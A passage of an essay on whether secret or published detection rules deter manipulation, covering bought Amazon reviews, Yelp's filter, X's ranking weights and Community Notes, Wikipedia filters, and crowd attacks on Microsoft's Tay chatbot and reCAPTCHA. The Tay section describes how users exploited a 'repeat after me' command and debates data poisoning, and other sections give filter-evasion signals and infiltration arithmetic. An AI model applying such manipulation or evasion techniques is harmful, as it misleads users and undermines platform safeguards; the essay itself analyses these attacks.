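For a $25 product that costs $15 to make (λ = 0.4), a review costs the seller about $19.40 and each extra sale earns $8, so the seller needs 2.4 extra sales to break even. If the product costs $20 to make, the seller needs 8.1. Buying reviews is therefore most profitable for a cheaply made product that can sell at the same price as a better one.

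The seller can do this calculation without knowing anything about Amazon's detector. Suppose Amazon deletes half of his bought reviews after he has paid for them but before any shopper reads them. He needs 4.8 extra sales from each surviving review to break even. If Amazon published its detector and he used it to reduce deletions to one review in five, he would need only 3. Publication would tempt some sellers to start buying reviews, but a seller who gets six extra sales from each surviving review would buy them either way.

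### The market on Facebook

Between October 2019 and June 2020, research assistants working for He and colleagues recorded about 1,500 products from private Facebook groups where sellers recruited reviewers. The groups were easy to find by searching Facebook for "Amazon Review". In 2020 about 23 were active on a typical day, with an average of 16,000 members each, though many people belonged to several. Facebook sometimes deleted groups, but new ones soon replaced them.

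The researchers then followed the products on Amazon. After recruiting began, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled, the average weekly rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. The higher ratings lasted only two to four weeks, but most of the products' gain in search position remained two months after recruiting stopped, even though sales had fallen by then. The researchers infer that Amazon wasn't using search position to punish these sellers, and suggest that it could.

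Customers were often disappointed with the products. Once sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell below where they had started and the share of one-star reviews rose. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when sellers began recruiting reviewers, more than 20% of new ratings were one-star two months after the recruiting ended. This is evidence against the theory that fake reviews mostly help good new products get noticed.

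Many sellers also cut prices or bought more advertising while recruiting reviewers, so the reviews may not have caused the whole rise in sales. Amazon's sudden purge of reviews in March 2020 allowed a better comparison. The sellers of 74 products happened to start recruiting around then, and their products gained almost no reviews. These products' sales ranks ended up about 45% worse than those of similar products whose sellers recruited at other times. The purge fell in the first weeks of the pandemic, which could have distorted sales, but the difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis as if the purge had happened four weeks earlier or later. So Amazon could remove most of the sellers' reward by deleting reviews quickly.

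### Sellers' guesses about Amazon's detector

The sellers had theories about what Amazon looked for. They told reviewers to find the product by searching for keywords instead of following a link, to wait ten days before posting, and to write long reviews with photos. They accepted only reviewers in the United States who had reviewed products before.

Some of these precautions don't seem to have worked. Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on these products, and the deleted reviews were about a fifth longer than the others and had almost twice as many photos. Amazon may have learned that unusually thorough reviews were often bought. Or it may have identified the reviewers in some other way, and their reviews were long because sellers had asked for long ones. The second explanation is more likely for the March purge, since those deletions were concentrated on particular reviewers.

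In either case, many sellers were paying for details that didn't protect them, much as the participants in Kenya changed the wrong behaviour when they hadn't seen the formula. The sellers could have corrected their mistakes if the detector had been published. This is the best evidence in the review studies that hiding a detector does some good.

Shoppers benefited little, however, because Amazon acted slowly. Half of the deleted reviews stayed up for more than 53 days, while half of the recruiting campaigns ended within about six days. Slow deletion makes it harder for sellers to learn which precaution failed, but they have little reason to care if a fake review has already helped sell the product by the time Amazon removes it.

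### Who cheats on Yelp

Yelp moves suspicious reviews to a separate list that outsiders can read. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) treated these filtered reviews as a rough measure of fraud. They studied more than 316,000 Boston restaurant reviews, about 16% of which Yelp had filtered.

Restaurants with few reviews or recent bad ones were more likely to have suspicious positive reviews. Chain restaurants, which depend less on Yelp because customers already know them, had fewer. When a restaurant faced new competition, it tended to get more suspicious negative reviews, presumably from rivals. According to WRKF (2013), Luca said that competition and incentives influenced the decision to cheat and that, to his surprise, ethics did not.

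Yelp's filter was equally secret for every restaurant, so secrecy can't explain why some cheated more than others. For the same reason, the study can't show how much more they would have cheated if Yelp had published the filter.

The measure of fraud also depends on the filter's accuracy. Yelp admits to hiding some genuine reviews, and if its filter hides more reviews from first-time reviewers, a restaurant that attracts many of them will look dishonest. Luca and Zervas therefore also examined businesses that Yelp had caught trying to buy reviews in an undercover operation, and found a similar pattern. If Yelp had disclosed the signals its filter uses, they could have checked for this bias directly.

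Attacking a rival with fake reviews costs less on Yelp than on Amazon. A Yelp reviewer doesn't have to prove that he ate at the restaurant. On Amazon, a seller who wants a confirmed buyer's review of a rival's $25 product has to pay the full price plus tax and fees, about $27, and any customers the rival loses may go to a different seller. He et al. therefore expected few fake negative reviews on Amazon. Requiring a purchase makes cheating more expensive even though everyone knows about the requirement.

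### Reconstructing Yelp's filter

Because Yelp published its filtered reviews, outsiders could train a model to imitate the filter. Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues did this with reviews of 85 hotels and 130 restaurants in Chicago (*What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, 2013). They tested their models on equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered reviews, so random guessing would have been right half the time.

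Models that used only the words of a review reached about 68% accuracy. The researchers then tried five facts about the reviewer:

- the most reviews posted in one day
- the share of positive reviews
- the average length of the reviews
- how far the ratings differed from other people's
- how much the reviews repeated each other

These five facts alone gave about 83% accuracy, and adding the words raised it to 86% for restaurants. People whose reviews Yelp had filtered differed greatly from other reviewers on some of these facts. About 75% of them had posted at least six reviews in one day, while 90% of the others had never posted more than three in a day.

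The copy was less exact than 86% suggests. Yelp had filtered about 143 of every 1,000 restaurant reviews. At the error rates from the test, the model would flag about 125 of those, but also about 140 that Yelp had kept. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that they could only speculate about Yelp's signals, which might include internet addresses, locations and mouse movements that outsiders can't see. Their model was also trained to match Yelp's decisions, so the test doesn't measure how well it detects fake reviews.

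Even without an exact copy, though, a cheat benefits from knowing not to post six reviews in a day. Marketers were already sharing such advice. Small Business SEM's *4 Things That Tend To Trigger Yelp's Review Filter* turned the Boston study into a list: extreme ratings, short reviews, infrequent reviewers and accounts without a profile picture. According to the blog, the findings supported what Yelp watchers had been saying for some time.

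### Would cheats evade a published filter faster?

Review sites argue that publishing their filter rules would invite attacks and so hurt honest businesses. Yelp keeps its method secret and keeps changing it, so the reviews it shows may change from day to day, according to PhocusWire's *How one user review site filters out dodgy content*.

The Amazon sellers' instructions support the sites' argument, since people who go to that much trouble over guesses about the filters would also use the real rules. As in strategic classification, how much they would gain depends on how hard each signal is to fake. Anyone can add a profile picture in a minute, but a long record of varied reviews takes months to build.

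Mukherjee and colleagues' results also suggest that a filter can still work without one of its signals. When they removed review length, the most useful of the five facts about reviewers, accuracy fell by only four or five percentage points. A full description of the filter would be more damaging, because cheats could then adjust for every signal at once.

None of these studies compares a hidden filter with a published one, so, as with search spam, there might be more cheating without secrecy. Some detection methods should still work well even if sellers know about them. Sellers who recruit strangers have to let strangers find them, so Amazon's staff can join the same groups that the research assistants joined. Sellers who knew this might move to smaller private groups, but they would then reach fewer reviewers.

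### AI-written reviews and the US ban

By their own figures, the sites still remove very large numbers of fakes. Amazon said it blocked more than 275 million suspected fake reviews in 2024, and Tripadvisor reported removing about 2.7 million fraudulent ones that year. Neither number measures how many fakes got through.

AI has made fake reviews almost free to write. This matters more on sites that don't require a purchase than on Amazon, where the product is most of the cost of a bought review. AI also weakens some of the signals that Mukherjee and colleagues used, since a language model can easily produce long reviews that don't repeat each other. But it can't give a new account years of history, so signals that are hard to fake should stay more reliable despite both AI and disclosure.

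A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has banned fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, since October 2024. It also bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, and the maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026). The FTC has been more lenient towards the makers of writing tools. In 2024 it barred Rytr from offering an AI service that generates reviews, but in December 2025 it decided the order unduly burdened AI innovation, Mondaq reports.

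Enforcement of the rule began slowly and did not depend on a secret filter. By December 2025 the FTC had alleged a violation in only one case, according to DLA Piper (2025). That month it sent warning letters to ten companies. KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) explains that the letters were prompted by consumer complaints and the companies' own submissions, and that they described conduct such as paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family.

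Two larger cases followed in 2026. Nelson Mullins' *Seeing Stars* describes a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement marketed for children's growth, over allegations that they rewarded customers for five-star reviews and had employees post fake ones. In May the government sued Premium Home Service, a Chicago company that the FTC alleges created thousands of listings for nonexistent home-repair firms and posted fake five-star reviews to dilute customers' real one-star reviews.

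Even an unlikely fine can change a seller's calculation. If the seller of the $25 product expected one bought review in 1,000 to bring the maximum penalty, the expected fine would add $53 to the $19.40 cost of each review, raising the number of extra sales needed to cover it from 2.4 to about 9. With so few cases, the real risk of a fine is probably much lower. It may be lower still for the sellers in the Facebook groups, since 84% of the products that He and colleagues could trace through US trademark records came from sellers in China.

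Fines also deter only people who have heard of them, so here the authorities have a reason to seek publicity. Similarly, when Yelp catches a business buying reviews, it posts a warning on the business's page. The FTC published a template of its December letters but kept secret the names of the ten companies that received them, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*.

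## Recommender systems whose rules were published

Google and Yelp keep their detection rules secret, but some other sites publish many of theirs. Twitter, now called X, released the code behind its recommendations in 2023 and far more of it in 2026. It also publishes the code and data for Community Notes, its fact-checking system. Wikipedia explains most of its defences against vandals and keeps the rest secret.

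### What Twitter released in 2023

On 31 March 2023, Twitter published part of the code that chooses posts for its "For You" feed. According to *Elon Musk's open-source Twitter code is 'completely dishonest' and akin to misinformation* (Robison, 2023), Twitter's owner, Elon Musk, wanted volunteers to help improve the code. He also presented the release as a way to expose any "shadow banning" (hiding people's posts without telling them).

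For each post, trained models estimate how likely a particular user is to like it, reply to it, report it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results, and posts with higher totals appear higher in the feed. Twitter published the weights separately from the code. According to Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (2023), a like counted half as much as a retweet, and a reply counted as much as 27 retweets. A report had a weight of about −369, according to helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*.

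Twitter withheld the trained models and the data. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that releasing them would have violated users' privacy, but that without them nobody could work out why a particular post had reached a particular user. Twitter also withheld most of the code for training the models that detect rule-breaking posts, because it worried that people would use the code to game the system.

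Messing found that the published code still contained some hints for cheats, such as the label "HighCryptospamScore" and explicit rules about which posts the system hides. But he also saw spammy accounts claim to have discovered the ranking parameters when they were actually looking at settings for a search tool. Some would-be manipulators evidently misread the code, as some participants in Kenya misread their formula.

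### The mass-blocking flaw

Readers found a weakness within three days. Someone opened a discussion on GitHub, the site hosting the code, titled "Recommendation Algorithm Manipulation via mass blocks" (quoted in jpluimers, 2023, *CVE-2023-29218*). The flaw's entry in CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws, is dated 3 April (MITRE, 2023, *CVE-2023-29218*). According to the US National Vulnerability Database, attackers could lower an account's reputation score by getting many accounts to unfollow, mute, block and report it, and people "exploited" the flaw "in the wild in March and April 2023".

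Twitter replied that the effect of these actions on ranking was "a conscious design decision, rather than a security vulnerability". In June MITRE marked the entry as disputed. Twitter had a reasonable argument for counting negative reactions. Narayanan had welcomed their high weight because it let people improve their own feeds by telling the system what they disliked. But this doesn't justify letting an organised group limit what everyone else sees, since a platform can remove a blocked account from the blocker's feed without lowering that account's reputation.

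The dates suggest that the release did not start the abuse. Twitter published the code at noon on 31 March, so if the NVD description is right, any attacks in March either happened in the last twelve hours of the month or came from people who hadn't read the code. The second is more likely for most of them, because groups had organised mass reporting for years and Twitter had let users share lists of accounts to block since 2015. These groups could guess, without seeing a formula, that blocks and reports would hurt their target.

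The release may still have encouraged more attacks in April. A much larger audience learned from the GitHub discussion that mass blocking worked, and the published weights made reporting look like the most damaging action. However, the NVD entry has no count of attacks before or after the release, and no measurement of how much reach any victim lost. The release probably revealed abuse that was already under way, but without those figures nobody outside the company can tell whether it also led to more. X could check its logs for a switch from blocking to reporting after 31 March, which would be expected if attackers had learned from the weights.

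Disclosure also did little to get the problem fixed. Outsiders found it quickly but couldn't make the company treat it as a problem. *Inside X's Recommendation Algorithm* (Analytics Vidhya, September 2025) still warned creators that reports, even false ones, would count against them for three months. Whether or not this was accurate, it gave anyone planning a campaign of false reports a reason to try.

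### What X has published since

Musk had promised to keep the 2023 code up to date, but X did not do so, according to Social Media Today. In January 2026 he promised a new release every four weeks, according to PPC Land (2026). X then published a new system built on the same kind of neural network as Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's AI company. A single model had replaced hundreds of hand-designed features, according to helloai. Glitchwire reports that the May release still lacked the weights and various thresholds. In July Musk promised to publish all of X's code after a security review, according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026).

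The largest release came on 13 August. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch report that it made the public code 10 to 15 times larger. It included the weights in use, the filters that hide posts, and parts of the spam detection. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists the main weights:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
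| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Block | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

The weights, 0.5 for a like and -234 for a report, multiply the model's predictions about one viewer. The system doesn't subtract 234 points each time someone reports a post. Readers who divided 234 by 0.5 wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, which would have invited mass reporting. X's developers added an explanation the next day, pointing out that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. The weight on reports is large because they are so rare. If a viewer has a 2% chance of liking a post and a 0.002% chance of reporting it, the prediction of a like adds 0.01 to the score and the prediction of a report subtracts about 0.005.

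Comments in the code also explain why mass reporting should do less damage than people feared. A negative reaction mainly affects what X recommends to people who behave like the person who reacted, and it counts towards ranking only if the post appeared in that person's home feed. So if a thousand people follow a link from a group chat and report the post, the ranking system should ignore their reports.

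This rule will still work when attackers know about it, though they could get round it, for example by following their target and waiting for its posts to appear in their feeds. That takes longer, and unless they also imitate the target's usual audience, they will mostly affect recommendations to people like themselves. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that coordinated reports could still influence the model's training or X's moderation, which are separate from the ranking formula.

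X may have designed this rule in response to the 2023 flaw, or it may have just wanted more accurate predictions. Leaving out reports from people who never received a recommendation should improve accuracy, because those reports are weak evidence of whether the recommendation was good.

### What X still withholds

*Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026), a blog post by Onyx Digital Intelligence, examines X's program for detecting coordinated spam in replies. The program sends a thread to a language model, which flags suspicious posts, and then applies fixed rules to decide whether to accept the result. X published the rules but withheld the model's instructions, with a comment in the code explaining that they were "excluded to reduce gameability."

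The published rules contain some facts useful to spammers. The program doesn't check replies to accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers. It discards the result when the model flags only one post, and it clears a suspect if the author of the thread has replied to him. A spammer could keep to small accounts or post one message per thread, but he would reach far fewer people. Publishing the exemptions also matters for accountability, because users can now object to the policy of skipping accounts with a grey badge, which X gives to governments and officials.

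The missing instructions would be more useful to a spammer. With a copy of them and a similar model, he could test his messages without alerting X, much as a spammer could with Google's leaked spam scores. X's decision to withhold the instructions therefore seems reasonable, but it prevents honest critics from checking whether the instructions treat some groups of users unfairly. X could let vetted researchers see them. Pensler writes in *Auf GitHub* that some unnamed researchers saw the ranking code before its release.

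Other gaps make the system harder to check. The anonymous guide *What's missing* (2026) lists several severity cutoffs that X had replaced with the placeholder 9.99, and notes that X hadn't published the trained weights of its full ranking model, though outsiders can run a much smaller version. Onyx Digital Intelligence adds that nobody outside X can confirm that the published code is the code X runs, though Musk's July announcement invited outside reviewers to check this.

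X has kept changing the weights since August. The commentator Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, reports that by December the weight for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72 and the weight for a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708. Measured in likes, the penalty therefore fell from about 86 to 79. People who copy a single number from a release can easily draw the wrong conclusion, such as that this penalty became harsher, and a marketer who relied on the August figures would have been using outdated ones within weeks.

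Some of the changes may be responses to gaming. Within about a week of the August release, Social Media Today was advising brands to write posts that people would share by copying the link. In November X added labels for posts that push readers to reply, share or click. X says posts with the reply label get no credit for predicted replies, but Mick couldn't confirm that this had taken effect, because one of the switches isn't public. The new labels don't prove that the release made the problem worse, since people have begged for replies for as long as social media has existed. X published this defence along with the signal it protects. Doing so is probably safe, because a post that asks for replies has to do so clearly enough for readers to notice, which also makes it easy to detect.

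### Community Notes

On Community Notes, volunteers write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful. X publishes the scoring code and, after a short delay, the notes and ratings, with aliases in place of contributors' names. Anyone can therefore download the data, run the code and check which notes X should display. Nobody can do this for the main feed, partly for privacy reasons. The feed learns from data such as how long someone looks at a post, whereas Community Notes contributors know when they join that X will publish their ratings.

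Counting votes would let the largest group decide every dispute. Community Notes instead looks for notes that people find helpful even though they usually disagree. The basic version of its model, which X has since extended, predicts the rating that a user u will give a note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general level of all ratings, i_u is higher for users who tend to rate everything as helpful, and i_n measures how helpful people find the note regardless of viewpoint. The last term multiplies the user's viewpoint, f_u, by the note's viewpoint, f_n, so it is positive when the two have the same sign and negative when they don't. X infers both viewpoints from patterns of agreement in the ratings rather than asking users about their politics. Its algorithm searches for the values that make the predictions as accurate as possible.

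The search also penalizes large values, five times more strongly for the i terms than for the viewpoints, so the model attributes a rating to viewpoint whenever it plausibly can. In the basic version, X displays a note if i_n is at least 0.40.

Suppose a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, μ is 0.5, and every i_u is 0. Users belong to two camps, with viewpoints of +1 and −1. If everyone rates a note as helpful, the model can predict this by setting i_n to 0.5 and f_n to 0, if we ignore the small effect of the penalty. The prediction is then 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for everyone, and X displays the note.

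Suppose the first camp finds a note helpful and the second doesn't. The model sets i_n to 0 and f_n to 0.5, which predicts 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the first camp and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the second. X doesn't display the note, even if the first camp is ten times larger.

An organised campaign might try to vote before the other camp has rated the note. The model then has only ratings of 1 from users with a viewpoint of +1, and any values of i_n and f_n that add up to 0.5 will fit. Because the penalty is five times stronger for i_n, the total penalty is smallest when f_n is five times as large as i_n, which makes i_n about 0.08 and f_n about 0.42. More votes from the same camp wouldn't raise i_n any further.

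To get a bad note displayed, attackers need accounts that appear to belong to the other camp. If ten honest members of that camp reject the note, 40 infiltrators must vote for it to raise the camp's average rating to 0.8 and i_n to 0.40. Each infiltrator must first build a history of rating notes as that camp would. Contributors also need a verified phone number and an account at least six months old, and they must rate other people's notes successfully before they can write any.

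Suppressing a good note is much easier, because requiring agreement between opposing camps gives each camp something close to a veto. Suppose ten people in each camp rate a note as helpful, so that i_n is 0.5. If three infiltrators in one camp then rate it as unhelpful, that camp's average falls to 0.77, i_n falls to about 0.38, and the note disappears.

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), by Truong and colleagues, supports this concern. The researchers ran X's Community Notes scoring algorithm on simulated raters and notes. In these simulations, bad raters could suppress helpful notes they targeted while making up only 5 to 20% of all raters. The algorithm also rejected a substantial share of helpful notes without any attack. On the real platform, X can look for suspicious patterns, which the simulated attackers didn't have to avoid. But because the code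 is public, the researchers could test the actual scoring method, and X could test fixes in the same way.

There is less evidence from the live system. In February 2025, after notes had contradicted claims about the popularity of Ukraine's president, Musk said governments and traditional media were increasingly gaming Community Notes. He gave no evidence, and contributors could simply have agreed that the claims were false. Outsiders can look for coordination in the public ratings, but they can't see the phone numbers and internet addresses that would help show that two accounts belong to the same person.

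Publishing the data also carries a risk, because an attacker can run the code and find notes just above the threshold, where a few votes would change the outcome. Yang and colleagues' attacker used exact view counts in much the same way. The delay before X releases new ratings reduces this risk, since many notes will have been settled by then.

The system's resistance to attack comes with slow and patchy coverage. In a study of more than 1.8 million notes, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2025) found that only 11.5% reached enough agreement for X to publish them, on average 65.7 hours after the original post. By then most people who will ever see the post have seen it. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) estimated that a note cuts later reposts by about 46%, but reposts over the post's whole life by only about 12%. The delays and gaps come from waiting for people with opposing views to agree, so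 X would have them even if it kept the method secret.

### Wikipedia's public and private filters

Almost anyone, including a vandal, can edit most Wikipedia pages, often without an account. The English edition's best-known automatic defence is ClueBot NG, a program that volunteers have run since 2010. It learns from edits that people have classified as vandalism or not. For each new edit, it calculates a set of statistics, including how typical the words are of vandalism, and a neural network turns these into a score. If the score is above a threshold, the program restores the previous version, usually within seconds.

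The operators of Wikipedia's anti-vandalism program publish its code, its method and the trade-off behind its threshold. If they let it wrongly undo 0.1% of good edits, it catches about 40% of vandalism, and at 0.25% it catches about 55%. A vandal can learn from this that many bad edits get past the program, but he could also learn that by trying a few. To use the documentation, he would have to make his edits look more like good ones, which defeats the purpose if he wants to shock people. The documentation is more helpful to someone who wants to insert a believable lie, and Wikipedia relies mainly on human editors to catch those.

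Geiger and Halfaker's *When the Levee Breaks* (2013) studied periods when ClueBot NG had broken down, a natural experiment on the value of quick repair. Other editors still removed the vandalism eventually, but they typically took almost twice as long.

Wikipedia also has edit filters, which check an edit before the site saves it. A filter can block the edit, warn the editor, tag the edit, or only log it. Anyone can read the rules of a public filter, but only administrators and a small group of trusted volunteers can read those of a private one. The public can still see a short, general description of it. The same volunteers write the filters and decide which to hide. Under the site's guidelines, they should hide a filter only where necessary, mainly when a persistent vandal could read the rule and adapt to it.

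In *You Shall Not Publish* (2020), Vaseva and Müller-Birn found that volunteers had hidden most of the filters they created in the first decade. Public filters tended to target common vandalism, such as blanking a page, while hidden ones often targeted particular people who kept returning. This division is sensible because a first-time vandal is unlikely to read a filter's code, but someone who has been evading bans for years might.

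The private filters are also the closest thing in any of these systems to the replaceable key in Kerckhoffs's principle. Everyone knows that filters exist and how the software applies them, and if a vandal works out a rule, volunteers can rewrite it in minutes. A vandal can often work out the rule when a filter visibly blocks his edits, while a filter that only records them is more like Swire's hidden camera.

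Secrecy makes these filters harder to challenge. If a private rule blocks an honest editor's edit, the editor can report the mistake on a public page but has to trust the people who can read the rule to judge the complaint. Vaseva and Müller-Birn's study describes how volunteers use filters but doesn't compare hidden rules with public versions of the same rules, so it can't show how much vandalism secrecy prevents.

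### Votes, accounts and repairs

The 2023 version of Twitter's system was the easiest to exploit, but this had little to do with how much the company had published, since Community Notes has disclosed far more, including its data. The main difference is the effect a hostile vote can have. According to the NVD, a block from any Twitter user could lower the target's reputation with everyone, and having more attackers made the attack more effective. In Community Notes, extra votes from one side achieve almost nothing. X's 2026 ranking rules fall between the two because they ignore reports from people who didn't receive the post in their feed.

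The difficulty of getting an account matters most where each account has influence. On Twitter, attackers could use the accounts they already had. A convincing infiltrator in Community Notes takes months to create, and the operators could increase that time if attacks became more common, much as the influence limiter lowers the starting reputation of new raters. Wikipedia can let people edit without that effort because an edit doesn't give later ones more influence. Ten thousand bad edits are a nuisance, but people can undo each one by restoring the previous version.

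For Wikipedia, the speed of repair matters more than what vandals know. If a vandal studies ClueBot NG and gets past it, readers may see the vandalism for a few minutes before a human editor notices. By contrast, a Twitter user in 2023 whose reputation had fallen after a mass-blocking campaign had no simple way to find out about the drop or reverse it. X began to address this in August 2026 with a tool that shows some users which labels have limited their posts. Social Media Today reports that X was testing it on a random group of accounts at least a year old.

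X and Wikipedia differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive. Comparing X with its own past would be more reliable, because X published weights for negative reactions in both 2023 and 2026 but changed which reports count. X could use its logs to measure how much reach the targets of mass-reporting campaigns lost in each period.

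## Chatbots and other systems attacked by organised crowds

Microsoft's Tay was the target of the best-known crowd attack on a chatbot. Its attackers mostly wanted to see what they could make it post, whereas the people who organised mass blocking on Twitter wanted to silence someone. Much of what Tay posted may have had nothing to do with learning, although writers often cite it as proof that a system that learns from the public will learn the worst from it.

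### What Microsoft told the public

Tay imitated the slang of an American teenager, and people could talk to it on Twitter, Kik and GroupMe. According to the bot's website, preserved in Know Your Meme's *Tay AI*, Tay got smarter the more you chatted with it, "so the experience can be more personalized for you". On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its speech to specific people.

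Read literally, this was a promise about each user's own conversations. Microsoft didn't say that one person's messages would change what Tay told everyone else, though the shorter line on the Twitter profile didn't rule that out. Microsoft also said it had cleaned and filtered the public data behind the bot. It did not explain how Tay learned, how quickly, or which messages the bot ignored.

### Sixteen hours

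Know Your Meme and the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) give times for the attack. The times agree if the blog used Pacific time and Know Your Meme used Eastern, which would put the first 4chan thread at about 2 pm Eastern. 4chan is an anonymous message board whose politics section, /pol/, is known for trolling.

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:14 am, 23 March 2016 | Tay posts its first tweet |
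| About 2 pm | A thread about Tay opens on /pol/ |
| About 7:50 pm | A Twitter user discovers that Tay obeys the command "repeat after me" |
| About 7:55 pm | Someone posts instructions on /pol/, with an example |
| Just after midnight | Tay signs off and Microsoft takes it offline |

For almost six hours, anyone could read that Tay learned from conversation, and technology sites were covering the launch, but there is no record of an organised attack during that time. A thread on 4chan's /pol/ board then brought the crowd to Tay. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) reports that a 4chan post encouraged people to flood the bot with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages. Know Your Meme says only that the post told users Tay existed, and that the thread drew 315 replies.

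In Exploring Possibility Space, doctoral student Russell Thomas went through the threads and found people trolling Tay more or less at random, with no sign that they knew how it worked. This amused them but gave them little control over it. Then a user stumbled on "repeat after me", which made Tay post whatever came next. Within about five minutes everyone on the board had the instructions, and they had roughly four hours to use them.

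Microsoft responded during the day by deleting tweets, and it also seems to have written some replies by hand. After people had tried for a long time to make Tay support Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in video games, the bot began answering questions about it with nearly identical statements that all genders are equal. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) took this as a sign that Tay's staff had stepped in.

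Microsoft's explanation changed over the next two days. It first attributed the problem to the bot's learning, telling the press that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". In a later statement, quoted by Eticas Foundation, it said users had abused Tay's "commenting skills". In its blog apology, it blamed a single vulnerability and a "critical oversight", despite what it described as extensive filtering and stress tests. The later explanations are more consistent with users exploiting a command than with the bot gradually absorbing bad language.

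### Copied, improvised or learned

Tay sent more than 96,000 tweets in about 16 hours, or about 100 a minute. Nobody has published a count of the offensive tweets, or of how many of them were copies.

The security specialist Davi Ottenheimer makes the strongest claim that Tay was copying. In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, he reports analysing tens of thousands of Tay's tweets and finding that the objectionable ones were "almost always" dictation. Attackers would dictate a slogan, crop the command out of the screenshot, and present the result as Tay's own opinion. He published only a small sample, which he admits was not random. The Verge also searched the tweets and, in *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), concluded more cautiously that many of the nastiest were copies.

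Tay also made statements that nobody had dictated. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum treats this as language that Tay had internalised from the trolls. Thomas thought it looked like an ordinary failure of a text generator, which had combined related words from a large body of text into a nonsensical sentence. If he is right, Tay could have produced it in its first minute online. The Verge also found that within 15 hours Tay had both called feminism a "cult" and said that it loved feminism. A bot that the crowd had successfully taught would presumably have been more consistent.

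CNN reports that people also tricked Tay into agreeing with hateful statements. This needn't involve learning either, because a bot built to be agreeable may agree with anything.

Evidence of learning would be a phrase that one user planted and Tay later used with a different user. Know Your Meme says this happened, but gives no example. Thomas at first believed that Tay stored and reused the phrases dictated to it, but he looked for a case, found none, and withdrew the claim the same day. Reference works such as PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning* still classify the episode as data poisoning. Microsoft could settle the question with its logs, but it has never released them. Based on the public evidence, Tay probably produced most of its worst tweets by copying, and it is unknown whether the crowd taught it anything lasting.

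The origin of the command is also uncertain. Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016) argues that it was a leftover rule from ALICE, an old open-source chatbot. Ottenheimer calls this proof, but the evidence is weaker than that. The public ALICE file that Thomas found has a rule for "repeat after me", but its scripted answer refuses to play word games. Only the neighbouring rule, for "repeat this", echoes the user. Tay may have used a modified version, or Microsoft's engineers may have written the command themselves.

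### The invitation or the exploit

Microsoft gave Tay's attackers almost no technical information, and they did not use what it gave them. The command they used worked by copying, so it would have worked just as well on a bot that never learned. A crowd found it by trial and error in a little under six hours, which is a rough measure of how long secrecy delayed the attack. Publishing Tay's list of commands would have saved the attackers that time, but it might also have let an outside tester spot the problem before launch, and removing one rule would have been an easy fix.

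Attention mattered more than the disclosure, and most of it came from the launch, which made Tay's replies public. Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) argues that a notice asking people not to send racist tweets would not have deterred the trolls, which is surely right. Leaving out the line about Tay getting smarter probably wouldn't have deterred them either.

But the line may have made the prank more appealing. Ottenheimer believes the trolls wanted to show they could teach a bot to say terrible things. Getting a bot to repeat a slogan is more impressive if its manufacturer has announced that it learns, because journalists and readers will then assume it learned the slogan rather than just repeated it. So the disclosure may have done more to shape how people understood the attack than to help it succeed.

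The information that helped the attack most that day was one attacker's 7:55 pm post to the others, and an operator can't prevent attackers from sharing information with each other.

### An agreed wrong answer

Seven years earlier, 4chan users had tried to corrupt a system whose workings really were public. reCAPTCHA, a test that websites used to keep out automated programs, asked visitors to type two distorted words from scanned books. In 2008 von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues explained in *reCAPTCHA* that the system had the answer for only one, the control word. Text-recognition software had failed to read the other, and the system used visitors' answers to digitise the book.

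reCAPTCHA counted each person's answer as one vote and each of two recognition programs' guesses as half a vote. A spelling needed 2.5 votes to win. If the first three people agreed with each other and with neither program, the system accepted their spelling and began using the word as a control word, testing other visitors against that spelling.

In 2009 *Time* magazine held an online poll on the world's most influential people, and 4chan users wanted the site's founder, known as moot, to win. Their programs voted automatically until *Time* added reCAPTCHA. Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* (2009) reports that the users first tried to write software to read reCAPTCHA's words, but gave up after a few days. They then agreed to type the same obscenity in place of every word reCAPTCHA didn't already know. Hackaday's *Time's Poll Hacked* explains that they hoped to flood reCAPTCHA's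 database with the obscenity so that a program could pass by typing it.

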